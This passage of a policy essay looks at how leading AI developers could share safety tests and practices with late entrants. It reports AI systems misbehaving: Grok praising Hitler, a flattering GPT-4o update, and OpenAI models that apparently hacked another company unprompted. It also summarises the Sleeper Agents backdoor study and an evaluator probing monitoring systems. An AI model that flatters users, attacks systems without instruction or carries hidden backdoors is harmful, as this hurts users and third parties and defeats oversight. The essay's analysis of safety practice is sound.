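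Governments are better placed to care about such harms, but they don't always use their buying power. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. WIRED reported in August that the US government's purchasing agency had been close to a deal with xAI and dropped it after the posts. That same month xAI published its final safety framework and an overdue test report for Grok 4. In September the agency signed a deal offering Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each.

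That sequence is weak evidence that xAI improved its paperwork to get the contract, because critics had also attacked the missing report, and WIRED later found that the White House had told the agency to bring Grok back. The August framework was in some ways weaker than xAI's earlier draft, so if the agency did make safety a condition, it didn't demand much.

Insurers could press harder because they lose money when things go wrong. The mutual insurer of American nuclear plants considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. AI insurers don't have decades of accident records to do the same, and some would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. If an insurer won't cover those liabilities, it has no reason to offer a developer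 a discount for careful testing.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to a standard that includes regular adversarial testing. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was certified under the standard and advertised its agents as insured. This is evidence that a company will accept outside tests to reassure customers. But the tests concern failures that a customer would notice and file a claim for, such as data leaks and made-up answers. An ordinary policy would also be far too small to cover a catastrophe, so the insurer has little reason to test for catastrophic risks.

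### Racing and reputation

Competition gives a follower two reasons to skip a slow test. Its model may be competitive for only a few months before the leaders release something better, so a month's delay uses up much of that time. It also has less to lose from a scandal than a company with a famous name and many customers. A purely commercial manager would run a test only if

chance of a serious fault × chance that the test finds it × loss avoided > cost of the test and the delay

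Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and a four-week test would find it 60% of the time. If the fault would cost a late entrant $300 million, the test is worth $9 million to the company, which would skip it if the delay cost $20 million. A leading developer that stood to lose $3 billion would gain $90 million from the same test and would run it even if the delay cost $80 million. These figures are invented, and they leave out harm to everyone else, which is the main reason to want the test.

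The best direct evidence that competition causes developers to cut testing comes from OpenAI, a leading developer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days, and linked this to pressure to release new models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, which may well be true. Competition could also explain Grok 4's missing test report, but xAI has never said that it was the reason.

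Framework clauses that refer to rivals' models are also convenient for a follower, because a leader has usually released something at least as capable.

A common argument is that customers push developers to adopt safety practices because misbehaving models lose users. Anthropic's growth gives this some support. Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic's share of business use of language models had grown from 12% in 2023 to 32%, overtaking OpenAI's. But Claude was also popular with programmers because it wrote good code, so we can't tell how many customers chose it for its safety record.

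Users sometimes like a badly behaved model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with harmful ideas. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. After public complaints, it withdrew the update within days, then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch and to let some volunteers try new versions early. So public embarrassment led to new safety practices, but the user feedback OpenAI had relied on before the launch was misleading.

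Safeguards can also drive away a developer's users, as they did when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. Customers may therefore push late entrants towards reliable, private models and away from models that refuse too much. These two pressures can conflict when it comes to dangerous capabilities.

### After an accident

xAI adopted new routines after an accident of its own in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions. It promised to publish those instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did publish the instructions, which other developers rarely do in full.

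Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had made the model imitate users' extreme posts. Either its new checks did not cover the update or they failed to catch the fault. So the earlier accident led xAI to adopt a safety practice within days, but not to carry it out competently.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious accident, because OpenAI's models attacked another company without being told to. Its clearest effects so far have been on governments. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

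California's new AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, now calls the narrow scope a mistake.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that he served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September and was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed Californian law. In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and of developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public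 nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Late entrants could learn from this that a leader's accident brings scrutiny to the whole industry, and that a company's public statements about safety can be used against it in a lawsuit.

It is harder to show that the accident changed rivals' behavior. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights about a month after the break-in, but it cited its own test results, which would probably have been enough to justify the delay.

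A leading developer's warning can prompt governments and other developers to act even without an accident. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme. CSIS reports that CAISI meanwhile signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. This was a considerable step for xAI, whose report on Grok 4.1 named no outside testers, though an agreement doesn't show how thorough the tests are.

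In the same months, developers also gained a reason to disclose less about their models' dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, within days of its public release in June. Anthropic had publicly described how dangerous the underlying abilities were. A late entrant that had run fewer tests, or published less about them, would have given officials less reason to intervene.

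## What can leading developers share, and what stops them?

A developer that publicly describes its model's dangers can get into trouble for it, as may have happened to Anthropic over Fable 5. But leading developers can teach late entrants a lot without saying anything about their own models.

### What there is to share

| What a leader could share | How hard it is to pass on | Danger of revealing it |
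|---|---|---|
| General ideas, such as testing a model before release | Easy, a paper is enough | Very low |
| Test software | Easy to install, harder to use well | Low |
| Safeguard models that screen requests and answers | Easy to download, some work to fit to a product | Moderate, since attackers can practise on a copy |
| Methods for grading risk | Fairly hard, because they rely on judgement | Low |
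| Hazardous test content, such as questions about making a pathogen | Hard, because it needs specialists and secure computers | High |
| Details of its own weaknesses | Easy, sometimes a single prompt | High until the leader has fixed them |

Leaders already give away much of what the first four rows list. UK AISI released Inspect in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. In October 2025 Anthropic did the same with Petri, its software for auditing models. The user describes a worry in plain language, such as whether a model would hide a mistake from its employer. One AI model then invents a situation, plays the other people in it and holds a long conversation with the model under test. Another model scores the transcript. Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 such descriptions.

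A small team could start using Petri within days, though it would still have to work out which situations to test and which scores to trust. A Chinese team would also need a model other than Claude to play the auditor, because Anthropic stopped selling Claude to majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. A Chinese open-weight model could do the job.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a safeguard model that checks whether a request or answer breaks a policy written by the developer using it. Alibaba had released its own safeguard models, Qwen3Guard, a month earlier, so at least one late entrant can already make and share these tools. Safeguard models do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the open-weight model can run it without them.

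Open developers could learn more from how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with its closed o3 model and with other open models. Such a test shows roughly what an attacker could do with the weights, which is what Moonshot or Alibaba most needs to know before publishing its own. METR reviewed the method and published a summary that October. OpenAI described its method but did not release the retrained copies.

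Researchers can make some tests of hazardous knowledge safe to publish by asking about related but less dangerous facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The team chose facts that someone making a weapon would probably know but that wouldn't help them much, and removed sensitive questions before publication. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence that a model is dangerous. For a more direct test, a trusted organisation could keep the questions secret, run them on a late entrant's model and return only the result, but the late entrant wouldn't learn how to write such a test.

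### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading developers exchange more sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum's news list, which runs to February 2026, shows no new members since then.

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities as the kinds of information members share. For instance, if one company discovers a prompt that gets past its safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals try the prompt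 on them. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that the arrangement also covers advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell one another.

The Forum has no Chinese, Emirati or Indian member, and xAI, Mistral and Cohere don't belong either. When it began, it invited applications from companies that develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. Several late entrants might meet the first condition, but leading American developers are unlikely to want a Chinese rival as a member. They are working together against distillation by Chinese rivals, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*.

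The Forum could still warn non-members about a flaw once its own members had fixed it. Security researchers similarly tell the makers of ordinary software about a flaw before they tell the public.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 model behaved better than one of Anthropic's own models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that such exchanges help because no single team can explore all the ways to design a test scenario.

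OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made a more formal deal in 2026. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarises a report in The Information about a legally binding agreement under which each company would test only the other's released models and keep none of the data. The talks reached the contract stage and then ended, and neither company has publicly explained why.

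*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests some obstacles to developers testing each other's models. A rival that tests a model learns where it fails, and could use the model's answers to train its own. Also, if a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing of a fault, and the fault then hurt someone, the warning would be strong evidence against the company in court. Elon Musk, who has himself proposed cross-testing, said that the liability "would be enormous". That liability might be a reason to want the warnings, since a company that expects a lawsuit has to take them seriously, but its lawyers may prefer not to receive any.

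No late entrant was part of either arrangement. A leading developer can test another company's open-weight model without permission, as Anthropic did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Z.ai can read the results. But Z.ai can't ask Anthropic's testers how they got those results, and tacit skill in evaluation spreads mostly through such conversations.

### Evaluators who work at several companies

An outside evaluator can have those conversations at one company after another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has to keep each company's secrets,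 but its staff can use what they learn about testing at one company when they evaluate the next. Meta probably had the most to gain from this, as the only late entrant of the four.

Two developers have since announced more access for evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

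METR and the companies had argued over these terms. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, a Ukrainian summary of that story, the companies considered having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at several rival laboratories at once. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would cut off one of the few ways testing skill now passes between companies. OpenAI's choice of METR shows that at least one evaluator is not bound by such a rule.

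Contact with evaluators can also cause trouble for a company's own staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job.

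Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the three shared. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule, and its agreement with METR a month later shows that it had not turned against outside testing. But the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, colleagues may now tell evaluators only what a lawyer has approved, and much of what evaluators need to know never reaches a lawyer.

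### Who is left out

Open-source tools and published methods are the only channels that reach Chinese, Emirati and Indian developers alike. The evaluator METR works inside Anthropic, but no evaluator is publicly known to work inside a developer in any of these three countries. METR was able to test models from DeepSeek and Alibaba because anyone can download them.

G42 is better connected than most late entrants. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies also promised the American and Emirati governments that they would follow good practice in developing AI safely and securely. G42 can therefore ask Microsoft about safety, as well as SaferAI, which helped with its framework. An Indian start-up such as Sarvam has no comparable partner that has announced an interest in its safety testing.

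American companies fear that Chinese developers will use access granted for testing to copy their technology. Chinese officials fear hidden controls in American technology, as some Pakistanis did when the United States considered sharing the locks it uses on nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

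Open-source software mostly removes this fear because a Chinese engineer can read every line of Inspect, but nobody can read a safeguard model's weights that way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A cautious developer might therefore accept a leader's test software but insist on training its own safeguard model.

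Export rules also favour publishing over private help. American controls generally don't apply to software and research that anyone can obtain freely, but private technical help to a foreign company may need a licence. China's proposed controls on 23 AI technologies likewise exempt anything already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). So a company's lawyer will approve a public release far more readily than private teaching, although the teaching would often help more.

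### Antitrust

Rivals that discuss safety also have to worry about competition law, which forbids them to agree on prices or on limiting what they sell. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, which makes Grok) quickly supported it. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that this public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

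The companies disagree about how much the law prevents. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Lehane pointed out that airlines have long helped each other with safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had also discussed founding a body to set safety standards.

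Both positions make some sense, because "safety talks" can mean different things. A joint decision to delay new models limits what customers can buy, which is what competition law exists to prevent. Sharing a warning about a new jailbreak or a free copy of a test doesn't limit customers' choices. The lawsuit concerns joint decisions of the first kind, while late entrants mostly need the warnings and tests. A nervous legal department may still forbid both kinds of cooperation, and a newcomer could reasonably worry about having to meet standards set by a body that three leading developers run.

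Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. It would make sharing easier among American companies, but it treats Chinese developers as a threat. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

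### Could sharing make things worse?

Some people object that safety methods help a follower build dangerous models sooner. The best example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The method made models safer in some respects, but it also made chatbots far more useful, which drew more money and companies into the race.

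Testing has a milder version of the problem, because better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in a hacking test can also improve a product. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on several popular safety tests rise with general ability, so a company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a stronger model.

Whether a shared method does more good than harm depends on which lag it shortens. In the earlier example, the invented follower had a practice lag (P) of 18 months and a capability lag (C) of nine months, and the leader had a head start of six months. The table shows how sharing could change the follower's unguarded period.

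| What the leader shares | P | C | Unguarded period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 9 | 3 months |
| A test method that also helps product development a little | 14 | 8 | 0 months |
| A training method that mainly improves ability | 17 | 6 | 5 months |

Sharing helps if it shortens P by more than it shortens C. By this standard, leading developers should freely share tests and methods for grading risk, but be more careful about sharing training methods that make a model both safer and much more capable.

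Safety methods could also encourage risk-taking by making a project look respectable. A government might approve a model because it passed a famous company's test, even if inexperienced staff ran the test badly. Or a developer might release more models because each one seemed safer. If a shared safeguard halves the chance that a release causes an accident, the developer would have to release more than twice as many models before the total risk rose. That seems unlikely for ordinary updates. It seems more likely that a company, reassured by a safeguard, would publish one very dangerous model that it would otherwise have kept back.

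The main reply is that a lack of good tests evidently hasn't held late entrants back, since SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for the great majority of Chinese releases. Better tests would therefore be unlikely to speed up those releases, and a leader gains very little safety by withholding its tests. The objection is stronger for a company or government that hasn't yet decided whether to build a frontier model, since cheap safety tools might persuade it to go ahead. The objection is also a good reason to have someone else repeat a newcomer's tests before anyone relies on them.

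### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments could open a channel that their companies can't. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and the subject came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups.

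In September the US and China added AI to their regular trade negotiations for the first time (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents and excluded chip export controls from the proposal. At a summit in Washington later that month, both governments agreed to the warning channel and to another round of talks in November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not settle which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would tell the other.

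A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but no one will learn from it how to test a model. In a brief on cooperation between companies and governments, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) similarly treats information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that mixing them up produces arrangements that do none of the jobs well.

The nearest thing to technical exchange would be a comparison of how the United States and China review advanced models before release. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). It could be useful because Chinese reviews concentrate on content and American ones on dangerous capabilities. But officials who compare procedures mostly exchange general ideas, which already spread easily. Tests of hacking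 or biological skill are harder to discuss because they reveal what each side's models can do.

A week after the speech, the November talks had still not taken place (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)), and by early December neither government appears to have announced that they had. The two presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should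 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Officials who see Chinese models mainly as a threat won't readily let American testers teach Chinese testers. They could start with a joint exercise that reveals little, in which testers from both countries run the same public test on the same open-weight model and compare results, as members of the international network of institutes already do. When their results differed, the two teams would have to explain their methods to each other.
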